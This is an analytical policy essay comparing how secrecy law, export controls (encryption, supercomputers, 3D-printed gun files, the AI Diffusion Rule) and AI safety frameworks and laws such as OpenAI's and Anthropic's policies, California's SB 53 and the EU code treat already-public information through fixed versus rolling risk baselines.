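Under current rules, a combination can be secret when its parts are not. Obama's order allows officials to classify a compilation if it reveals a relationship that the separate items do not, and that relationship meets the ordinary standards for secrecy. For example, if one public document places a project at a certain site and another describes what the project makes, the two together reveal what the site makes. The Energy Department's rules also allow officials to classify a large collection of unclassified nuclear information if its selection, arrangement or completeness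 adds enough value, even if no single new fact emerges.

A rule that classifies a collection of public information can stop an official from publishing it, but does little to stop anyone else from assembling the same collection. The parts remain public, so the skill and patience needed to put them together are the secret's main protection.

Language models reduce the work of choosing, checking and connecting public facts. A developer may say that a model adds no risk because everything in its answers is already on the internet. That would be a good defence if the danger lay only in the facts. If the danger also lies in connecting them, or in choosing and checking them, the developer needs evidence from uplift trials, and a list of public sources is not enough. The government's argument alone also does not prove that a particular compilation is dangerous.

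### Official acknowledgement and silence about leaks

The Freedom of Information Act lets people request government records, but agencies can withhold records that they have properly classified under an executive order, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains. People who request such records often argue that the information is already public. In *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), a case about a historian's request for files, the federal appeals court in Washington set three conditions for this argument to succeed. The information requested must be as specific as what the government released before, it must match the earlier release, and that release must have been official and documented.

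Suppose newspapers report that an intelligence agency had an office in a certain city in 1975, and a retired officer confirms it in a memoir. A request for records about the office would fail, because neither disclosure was official. If the agency's director had testified only that it worked "in the region", the testimony would be too general to support the request. If the director had named the city but spoken only about 1975, the testimony would not cover a request about 1985.

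Official confirmation of published information can help an adversary by showing which account is right. Withholding it can therefore be useful, though it can look absurd when everybody believes the newspapers. If four rival accounts of a technical process are public, one of them is right, and a foreign laboratory needs two years to try each, the laboratory would take five years on average to succeed by testing them in random order. An official who confirmed the right account would cut that to two years, saving the laboratory three years on average without disclosing any new technical detail.

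The Code of Federal Regulations bars Energy Department staff, and everyone else with access to nuclear secrets, from confirming or expanding on the accuracy or classification of suspected secrets in open literature, because a comment could do more damage than the original disclosure. Agencies can also refuse to say whether a record exists if its existence is secret. For such a policy to work, officials have to stay silent about false reports as well as true ones. If they denied every false report, people would soon treat silence as confirmation.

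Trying to enforce secrecy can draw attention to the secret, as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* did. By going to court, the government revealed that it took Morland's account seriously, and the publicity led Hansen and others to look into the subject.

AI developers could face a similar conflict. OpenAI has promised to disclose any cut in safeguards that it makes because a rival's model is less protected. That disclosure could also alert potential attackers to a dangerous, poorly protected model that some of them might not have known about. OpenAI could reduce this risk by giving the rival's name and the technical evidence only to a regulator, but the public would then be less able to check its decision.

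### When secrecy becomes a fiction

Critics argue that these rules can treat information as secret after it has become public. After WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House budget office told agencies that the documents were still classified and that employees should not read them on ordinary work computers, even though foreign governments could read them freely. The nuclear rules likewise require people with access to secrets to stay silent about public claims that anyone else can debate. An error in the open literature may survive because the experts who could correct it are not allowed to. Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, told the court that the country's security did not lie in "an oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy".

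The system also tends to keep too much secret. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper argues that this keeps the public and lawmakers from being able to judge whether the government is acting lawfully and effectively. She reports that in 2017 agencies made 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, which apply earlier decisions to new documents. The government has published no such totals since because agencies' data were poor. Harper wants Congress to define the standards for secrecy and make agencies spend a tenth of their classification costs on declassification.

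These drawbacks are serious, but a rule that automatically declassified leaked information would have its own. Anyone could end a secret's protection by leaking it, and officials would then be free to confirm and explain it. Keeping information's legal status separate from whether it is public prevents this. Under a rolling baseline, a careless AI developer has a power comparable to the leaker's, because the capabilities it releases become part of the baseline for judging later models.

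The formal baseline does not change when secret information becomes public, but officials must keep some account of such releases and can later declassify the information. If a leak of nuclear information is authoritative or credible enough, the Energy Department must consider declassifying that information. The department also reviews its classification guides at least every five years. Under a law reproduced in the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions*, the Secretary of Energy must tell congressional committees each quarter about any accidental releases of Restricted Data during the declassification of other records.

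An AI regulator that fixed its baseline would need a similar account, but it would be harder to compile. A classification officer can compare a leaked page with the secret original, whereas the regulator would have to establish what people can do with the models in circulation, which changes as they learn to use and modify them.

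## Export control exemptions for published information

American export controls generally stop applying to a technology once someone has published it, whereas a nuclear secret remains legally secret even after a leak. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses, and some less sensitive military items. Sending a listed item abroad, or showing a listed technology to a foreigner inside the United States, may require a licence.

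Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as it stood in August 2026, unclassified technology or software counts as published, and so falls outside the regulations, once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Libraries, open conferences, subscriptions that anyone can buy and public websites all count. Sending a manuscript or dataset to a journal's editors for publication also counts, so authors need no licence to submit their work.

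This general test does not depend on how dangerous the information is. A publisher who breaks a promise may still keep the exemption. An official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives the example of a researcher whose Energy Department grant requires the department to clear papers before publication. Even if the researcher publishes without clearance, the paper is outside the EAR, although the researcher could face penalties under other laws.

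Section 734.8 extends the exemption to work that is not yet public. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it covers technology and software from fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. A scientist can therefore discuss unpublished results with a foreign colleague. The exemption does not apply if the researchers have accepted secrecy for commercial or national security reasons, and it does not cover controlled technology they receive to do the research.

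The State Department controls weapons under separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These exempt information in the "public domain", including anything in bookshops, public libraries and patents. For other kinds of public release, the definition requires prior approval from the responsible government agency, so officials decide while a refusal can still stop the information from spreading.

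The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, also exempts basic scientific research and anything in the public domain. Its definition of public domain is close to the American test for publication. Copyright alone does not take something out of the public domain under this definition, but a licence that forbids people to pass on copies might. Some downloadable models could therefore fall outside the definition, as Meta's first LLaMA models probably did when researchers had to apply for them.

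### Three reasons for the exemption

Governments have exempted published information to protect free speech and help science, and because controlling it seems futile. In the United States, requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, the kind of measure the judge imposed on *The Progressive*, and courts rarely allow one. Scientists need to check and extend one another's work. A 1985 directive from President Reagan said that fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify research where it needed secrecy. Controls also seem futile because a US licensing office cannot stop a foreign engineer from reading a book already in the engineer's local library.

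Free speech and science can justify letting someone publish dangerous information for the first time, but futility justifies lifting controls only after the information has spread. A developer about to publish a model's weights cannot argue that controlling them is futile, because they are still on its own computers. The EAR exempts the initial publication as well as the copies that follow, so futility alone cannot justify the exemption.

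### Encryption

Until 1996 the United States controlled most encryption software as a weapon. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The department replied that both were munitions and that he needed a licence. In a similar case in 1994, it decided that a book containing encryption programs was in the public domain but that a disk containing the same programs was not.

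Bernstein sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In November 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the arms rules to the EAR. The judge ruled against the new controls too, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The court later withdrew that opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case.

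The larger panel never ruled. In January 2000 the government let people post encryption source code publicly without a licence if they told officials where to find it, and in 2003 the judge dismissed the rest of the lawsuit. The litigation put pressure on the government but set no binding national rule that publishing code is protected speech. Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. The case for protecting weights looks weaker than the case for source code, since nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the model will do.

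For a few years, encryption had something close to an anchored baseline. In his 1996 order, Clinton stated that exporting encryption could harm national security even if foreigners already sold comparable products, so he excluded it from the usual procedure for ending controls on goods available abroad. The government abandoned this position under pressure from the courts and from American software companies, which were losing sales.

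The policy also did lasting damage. Companies had made versions of their products with weak encryption for foreign customers so that they could get export licences. Websites still supported the weak encryption long after the rules had changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some modern browsers to use it.

According to the eCFR, published encryption software remains subject to export controls unless it is publicly available and its source code meets separate criteria. Since 2021, those criteria have required notifying the government only when the encryption is non-standard. The notice gives officials a record of what has become public, though it cannot stop the software from spreading.

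### Computers and foreign availability

Computers are physical goods, so publication does not exempt them from export controls. Instead, as faster machines have spread, the government has raised the performance limit above which an export needs a licence. During the 1990s it measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limits below applied to military buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

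| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years, doubling about once a year. In 2006 the government changed the unit to weighted teraflops and set the limit at 0.75. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) amended the entry again, setting the limit at 70 from March of that year.

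The first of these decisions relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that 7,000 MTOPS computers soon would be. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 1998 that the study lacked evidence for this claim. Officials who rely on a forecast can raise the limit before the computers have spread, and the exports this allows then help make the forecast come true.

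Congress tried to make presidents consider absolute risk as well. A 1997 law required them to justify each increase with a report on foreign supplies of such computers, their military uses, and the effect on national security. When GAO reviewed the 2002 increase, it found that the president's report did not adequately cover these questions. This suggests that a duty to assess absolute risk may not be enough by itself, because officials can concentrate on how widely a product is available, which is much easier to show.

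GAO also argued in 2000 that the limit had become ineffective because foreign buyers could link many permitted computers to get the power of a forbidden one. This supports the case for raising limits, but it suggests the government was measuring the wrong thing.

A separate procedure, called foreign availability, can end a control when buyers can get a comparable product abroad. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a company could submit evidence to Commerce that a controlled product had a foreign equivalent. The equivalent had to be of comparable quality and actually available to the restricted countries from outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. If Commerce agreed, it had to drop the licence requirement unless the president found that this would harm national security. In that case, the president had up to 18 months to persuade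 the foreign supplier's government to impose its own controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced the 1979 act, still requires a process for assessing foreign availability.

This is a rolling baseline with better safeguards than most AI developers' policies have. It requires evidence of quality and quantity, and it gives the government time to negotiate a change to the baseline before accepting it. Open-weight models would remove much of that protection. One set of weights can supply every buyer in the world, so the quantity test means little, and a foreign government that agrees to new controls cannot recall copies already released.

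The government can also tighten controls on physical goods again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) records that the bureau restricted exports of advanced chips to certain destinations in October 2022 and extended the controls to more countries in 2023. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a further rule under which chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if their use changes. The government can still find a data centre and its owner, but it cannot find everyone who has downloaded a file.

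### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for making a mostly plastic pistol on a 3D printer. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department told the group to take them down. The group complied and later sued. In 2018 the department agreed in a settlement to let the group publish the files, but several states went to court and blocked the agreement.

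Meanwhile, the government was preparing to move many ordinary firearms, and the technical information about them, from the arms rules to the EAR. Under the usual publication test, any gun file already online would then have been exempt from export controls. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) contained only one exception to that test, for encryption. When Commerce began regulating the firearms in 2020, it added a second exception for gun files, section 734.7(c), but litigation delayed their transfer until 2021.

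The exception applies to files for producing a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. Such a file stays subject to export controls even after someone posts it online, if it is in an electronic format and "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment. A book about gunsmithing remains exempt.

This stops the legal ratchet, because a publisher still needs a licence to export a covered file that someone else has already posted. But people can still find such files online. The rule gives reputable websites a reason not to host them, which probably deters casual users more than determined ones, as with model weights.

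The distinction between a ready-to-use file and an explanation could apply to model weights, which a computer can run without anyone understanding them. Dangerous models would be harder to define than gun files, which either produce a firearm or do not, because a single language model may help with thousands of harmless tasks and a few catastrophic ones.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the first American export controls on AI models themselves. The rule created category 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) believed that no existing model had reached that level but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

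Sending such weights to any country would require a licence, with an exception for companies based in certain allied countries if they stored the weights securely. BIS would presume against granting licences elsewhere. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) points out that a Chinese company could have needed a licence to transfer its own model to another company in China.

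Mondaq lists three exclusions:

- Weights that someone had "published" within the meaning of section 734.7.
- Closed models developed from published weights, if the additional training used no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.
- Closed models less powerful than the most powerful model with published weights, with power measured by the number of operations needed for training.

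The last exclusion made the threshold a rolling baseline. If P is the number of operations used to train the largest published model, the rule controlled a closed model only when its own training had used at least

max(10²⁶, P) operations.

Suppose an American company has a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and needs a licence to send its weights abroad. A developer in another country then publishes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶. The American company no longer needs a licence, although its model has not changed and no official has decided that exporting the weights is safe.

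The Diffusion Rule set no limit on published models, so a publisher could raise the threshold as far as it chose in a single step, whereas an ordinary margin would limit the size of each step. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the rule did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of weights for open models.

Training compute is also an unreliable measure of danger. A published model might use a great deal of compute and still be mediocre because its developer used poor data or inefficient methods, yet its publication would have exempted a more capable closed model trained with less. A closed model trained with ten times as much compute as an open one would have stayed under export controls, even if the open model was efficient enough to outperform it.

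BIS had reasonable grounds for a moving threshold. By law, it must concentrate on technologies that could seriously threaten national security, and it judged that the danger of theft or diversion might be greatest for the largest and most advanced models of the day. If a better model is free to download, requiring a licence to export a worse one burdens the company with no obvious benefit. This reasoning is sound when the two models are comparable, but the rule did not require anyone to check that they were.

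### Withdrawal, and the position in late 2026

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports that on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes a Commerce Department statement that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Most of the public dispute concerned limits on chips, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of what officials thought of the exclusions for open models.

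The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. In March 2026 Commerce withdrew a draft rule on worldwide chip exports, according to Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*. On 16 November BIS released a rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. It also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the new rule was due to take effect on 19 November. Its requirements concern chips and computing power, so they do not replace the threshold for model weights.

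Commerce can still act against particular closed models, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* says the order came in an unpublished letter and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Such a letter can take effect much faster than a regulation, but other companies cannot read it to learn what level of risk the government accepts.

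R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist, such as shipments of numbered goods that inspectors can track. But Anthropic disabled both models, which suggests that a company running a closed service can also be a chokepoint, at least while it keeps the weights private.

### Publishing to escape control

Under the Diffusion Rule, a company could have been barred from giving its model weights to one foreign customer but allowed to publish them for everyone. The rule's security guidelines required a company to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices, and to limit how fast information could leave through every connection to them, to qualify for an approved data centre. But the guidelines, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also state that nothing in them prevents "intentional publication of model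 weights, data, or code".

Most leading developers would have had little incentive to publish a model just to avoid licensing. A company that makes its money from a closed model would lose far more by giving it away than by applying for licences. The incentive would be stronger for a company that makes its money from chips, cloud computing or advertising, or for one that the licensing office would probably turn down. The Chinese company in Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's example could have published its model instead of seeking permission to share it with a neighbour.

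A developer might also have tried to exempt its closed model from the controls by publishing a less capable model trained with more computing power, but this would have been expensive. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 139 million chip-hours and costs roughly $280 million. Accidental drift was more likely than deliberate manipulation, because a developer that published a large model for ordinary commercial reasons would have raised the threshold for everyone else at no extra cost.

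BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no record of how developers would have responded. The restrictions of June 2026 may have created a similar incentive through customers. Mondaq describes leading Chinese models as downloadable and "free of an American off switch". A foreign bank that fears losing access overnight has a reason to choose such a model even if it performs slightly worse, and that choice rewards the company that published the weights. Low prices also attract customers to these models, so it is hard to say how much fear of sudden restrictions matters.

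### What control of public information can achieve

Opponents of export controls argue that restricting technology everyone can already get does a lot of harm and achieves little. Nvidia's Ned Finkle objected that the Diffusion Rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs", as quoted in FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule had signalled to 120 countries that they might not be able to count on American AI. If those countries bought from China instead, the United States would lose sales and influence without keeping the technology from anyone.

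Export controls on encryption burdened researchers and weakened products, while people abroad could write the same programs or type them in from a book. Controls on published model weights would face similar problems, and enforcing them against ordinary users could mean searching private computers for files. Researchers who found dangerous flaws in open models might also need licences to share their work with foreign colleagues.

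The argument is much weaker before a model's first publication. It also does not justify exempting a closed model from controls just because an open one was trained with more computing power. The closed weights are still secret and may give a foreign military something the public model cannot. To know whether a licence still protects anything, officials would have to compare what the two models can do, as the foreign availability procedure requires for other goods.

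## Fixed baselines already written into frameworks and laws

The Diffusion Rule's threshold would have risen whenever someone published a model trained with more computing power. Some developers' safety frameworks and California's law on advanced AI instead use baselines that new releases cannot change. Some of these are date anchors, which compare a model with the tools available in a stated year. Others are source anchors, which exclude anything that comes from an AI model, regardless of when it appeared.

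### The years in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". This baseline excludes ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and all later chatbots.

OpenAI also uses 2021 as a reference point when it decides which dangers to track. A danger must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause the harm without advanced AI, using only existing tools such as those available in 2021. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria, but Meta, which also uses the term "net new", counts other companies' advanced models among existing resources. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, the harm it makes possible can therefore count as net new for OpenAI but not for Meta.

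OpenAI uses 2024 as its baseline for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One way to reach the Critical threshold is to improve models by a generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that equivalent progress took 20 weeks in 2024.

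The date matters because without it a company could compare each year with the one before. If progress sped up by 50% every year, each annual comparison would show only a 1.5-fold increase. After four years, though, progress would be about 5.1 times as fast as at the start (1.5⁴), enough to cross OpenAI's Critical threshold.

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds don't specify a baseline date. A model is rated High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. An assessor could argue that a bottleneck no longer exists if a public model has already removed it. The meaning of "reasonably hardened" will also change as defenders improve their systems. That is a good reason for a threshold to move, and a much stronger one than a rival's release, because a model that can only break into outdated systems becomes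 less dangerous as people replace them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new laws in California and Europe, repeats the 2021 comparison. When it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It is unclear whether the new version will keep the 2021 baseline.

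### A fixed threshold with adjustable safeguards

The 2021 baseline determines whether a model is High, but not how much protection it then needs. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the planned safeguards are sufficient, and the framework lists four things for it to consider: the model's capabilities, the associated risks, the safeguards themselves and "the baseline risk from other deployments". The last is a rolling baseline, which the group estimates by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and the public evidence about their safeguards.

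It is also easier to overlook than OpenAI's competitor clause. That clause has conditions, such as public acknowledgement, that do not apply to the ordinary decision about whether safeguards are sufficient. The group could therefore approve lighter protections partly because of rivals' models without invoking the clause. There is no evidence that it has done so.

Suppose an OpenAI model without safeguards would add 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and the group will accept 0.05 points. Safeguards must then remove 90% of the added risk. Before OpenAI releases the model, a rival publishes an open model without safeguards that adds 0.4 points. Compared with this new level, OpenAI's model would add only 0.1 points without safeguards, so its safeguards need to remove only 50% of the added risk. The model is still High because its abilities relative to the tools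 of 2021 have not changed. But the two releases together have added 0.45 points, nine times the increase the group was originally willing to accept.

There is a reasonable case for this design, because whether a model is dangerous and whether a safeguard would prevent harm are separate questions, and the second depends on what attackers can use today. OpenAI's fixed threshold at least prevents it from classifying a dangerous model as harmless because a rival has released something similar. The company also promises to publish information about its safeguards for any model above High, although it may redact or summarise that information. Outsiders might then notice if the safeguards got weaker, but the threshold would not stop OpenAI from weakening them.

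OpenAI's newer governance framework may leave less room for such adjustments. Its rules for accepting risk do not mention rivals' safeguards, and it forbids deployment if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But it does not set a numerical limit for acceptable risk, and it supplements the Preparedness Framework rather than replacing it.

### Anthropic's comparison with the models of 2023

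Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a dated baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if it would let a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes design and use a weapon that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

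This baseline includes GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so it is an anchored post-AI baseline. The wording is looser than OpenAI's. The footnote offers 2023 only as an example, so Anthropic could adopt another baseline without amending its policy. The threshold also refers to scarce expertise that is "currently" the main barrier to such weapons. If open models made that expertise common, an assessor could argue that it was no longer a barrier, although the footnote counts against that reading without ruling it out.

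Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has no baseline date. It applies to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, without specifying what that help is compared with. Anthropic's system cards use a 2023 baseline, but the company can change that in the next card without revising the policy.

A fixed baseline also doesn't stop a company from changing how much help counts as too much. Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, saying the new version better matched the threat it was concerned about. It revised its automated-research threshold in April and again in July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the revised thresholds, and the policy includes a change log, so readers can at least see that the wording has changed.

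### Measuring a doubling in the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research uses a condition instead of a year. The company considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at twice the rate of both of these:

- The rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI to AI research.
- The fastest rate it has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.

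It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

A footnote defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. In its example, each year developers increase training compute threefold and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two years at that rate compound to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled when that increase happens in one year. An 18-fold increase in a year would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace, because log 18 ÷ log 9 is about 1.32.

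This makes the threshold harder to meet than it first appears. If compute still grows threefold a year, algorithms must supply the remaining 27-fold gain. Since 27 is 3³, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If AI tools only doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the total yearly gain would be 3 × 9, or 27-fold, which is 1.5 times the normal pace.

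To use this baseline, assessors must decide when AI's contributions became significant. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The earlier period began in March 2024, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If AI tools had already made progress 10% faster during that period, the true ratio would be 1.9 × 1.1, or 2.09, which is just over the threshold.

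Another adjustment lowers the ratio. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, progress without AI would also have sped up, to about 1.18 times the earlier rate, and the actual pace would be only 1.6 times the pace without AI. The same evidence can therefore put Anthropic above or below its threshold, depending on how assessors estimate progress without AI.

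Version 3.4 of the policy resolved a related ambiguity by comparing the pace of progress with the earlier pace rather than with the pace expected without AI. Suppose progress would have slowed from 14 index points a year to 5 without AI, but AI tools keep it at 14. Progress is 2.8 times as fast as it would have been without the tools, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met because the actual pace has not increased. It reasons that such a trend may well continue without accelerating. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, though a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without meeting the threshold.

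This anchor has already affected a decision. When Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, it could not use its rivals' progress as a reason to conclude otherwise. But outsiders cannot easily check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zinner notes that the redactions included forecasts for future models. Anthropic based its finding partly on what it expects from such models.

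Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what was driving the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

### California's exclusion for public information

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes risk from information that is already publicly accessible in "a substantially similar form", but only if the information comes from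 "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks.

The second condition prevents developers from using one model's answers to excuse another's. Suppose a model released in 2026 explains a dangerous procedure that nobody has published, and a competitor's 2027 model gives the same explanation. The competitor cannot exclude the risk on the grounds that the first model already made the information available, but it could if a textbook contained a substantially similar explanation.

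SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, contained a weaker version of this anchor. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources other than a "covered model" or its derivatives. Covered models were mainly those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A smaller model could therefore count as an outside source, so the baseline would have risen as small models became more capable.

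| Where people could already get the information | Excluded under SB 1047? | Excluded under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| A public textbook | Yes | Yes |
| A small AI model not derived from a covered one | Yes, if reasonably accessible | No |
| Another company's largest AI model | No | No |
| A public web page that copies an AI model's answer | Probably | Probably |

The last row shows a weakness in both texts. A web page is not a foundation model, even if a foundation model wrote all of it, so if someone posts the 2026 model's explanation on a public forum, the 2027 developer can argue that the forum is a separate source. A court might consider where the information originated, but the wording does not clearly require it to. As people publish more AI-written text, AI capabilities could enter the baseline this way.

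The phrase "substantially similar form" in SB 53 provides some protection when information is scattered across sources. In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that assembling public facts could create a new danger. A developer whose model combines ten facts from ten journals might not be able to rely on SB 53's exclusion, because no single source presents them in a similar form.

SB 53's fixed baseline applies only to information a model outputs. The law also covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but the definition sets no comparable baseline for them. A developer might argue that its model did not "materially contribute" to an attack because the attacker could have used another model. The asbestos cases suggest that a court need not accept this argument, but the statute does not settle it.

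SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it sets no limit on acceptable risk and lets them choose their own thresholds. They can revise the framework as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. OpenAI could therefore replace the 2021 baseline in its framework with a 2026 one if it explained why. SB 1047 had a weaker baseline, but it would have imposed a stronger duty by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

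New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, had no exclusion for public information and would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, drops that ban and closely follows the definitions in California's law, so the same source anchor probably applies in New York.

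### Fixed and moving comparisons in the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lets a company do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the company does not have to appoint independent outside evaluators for the risk in question.

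Under the code, a reference model must have been on the market before the code's publication, or have completed the full risk assessment with acceptable results. The company must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from a negligible margin of error, and must not create materially different dangers.

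This rule resembles GAMAB, the "at least as good" principle in European transport. A dangerous public model does not qualify as a reference merely because people can already use it. Some drift is still possible if companies keep choosing newer references, since small testing errors could accumulate. Companies could avoid this by comparing each new model with the original reference.

The European code's security rules use a rolling baseline. They exempt a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Each more capable open release can therefore exempt additional closed models. The Diffusion Rule had a similar exclusion, but the code improves on it by comparing capabilities instead of training compute.

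The exemption is reasonable when the open model is better at everything that matters. It is riskier if assessors rely on an overall score, because a closed model could be worse overall but better at one dangerous task, such as finding faults in laboratory work. The exemption also does not by itself allow a company to weaken its filters. As Williams and colleagues point out, the code covers safety and security measures under separate commitments.

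### What happens as the date recedes

A baseline tied to a date is hard to apply. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 could mean the tools available in January or those available in December. In July of that year, Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, and in November OpenAI removed the waiting list for GPT-3. A developer could resolve this ambiguity by naming a day and listing the tools. But researchers still couldn't recreate the conditions of 2021 for a trial, just as they can't recreate the internet of 2023.

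The comparison also becomes harder to interpret as other technologies improve. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 15% can do it with today's equipment and no AI, and 30% can do it with today's equipment and a new model. The success rate has tripled since 2021, but the model only doubles today's rate. If the developer attributes the whole increase to the model, it may impose safeguards that would be unnecessary if laboratory equipment were better controlled.

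Giving both groups today's equipment and withholding only AI would isolate the model's effect. This replaces a baseline fixed by date with one defined by excluding AI. The tripling measures how much easier the task has become, and the doubling measures how much of that is due to AI.

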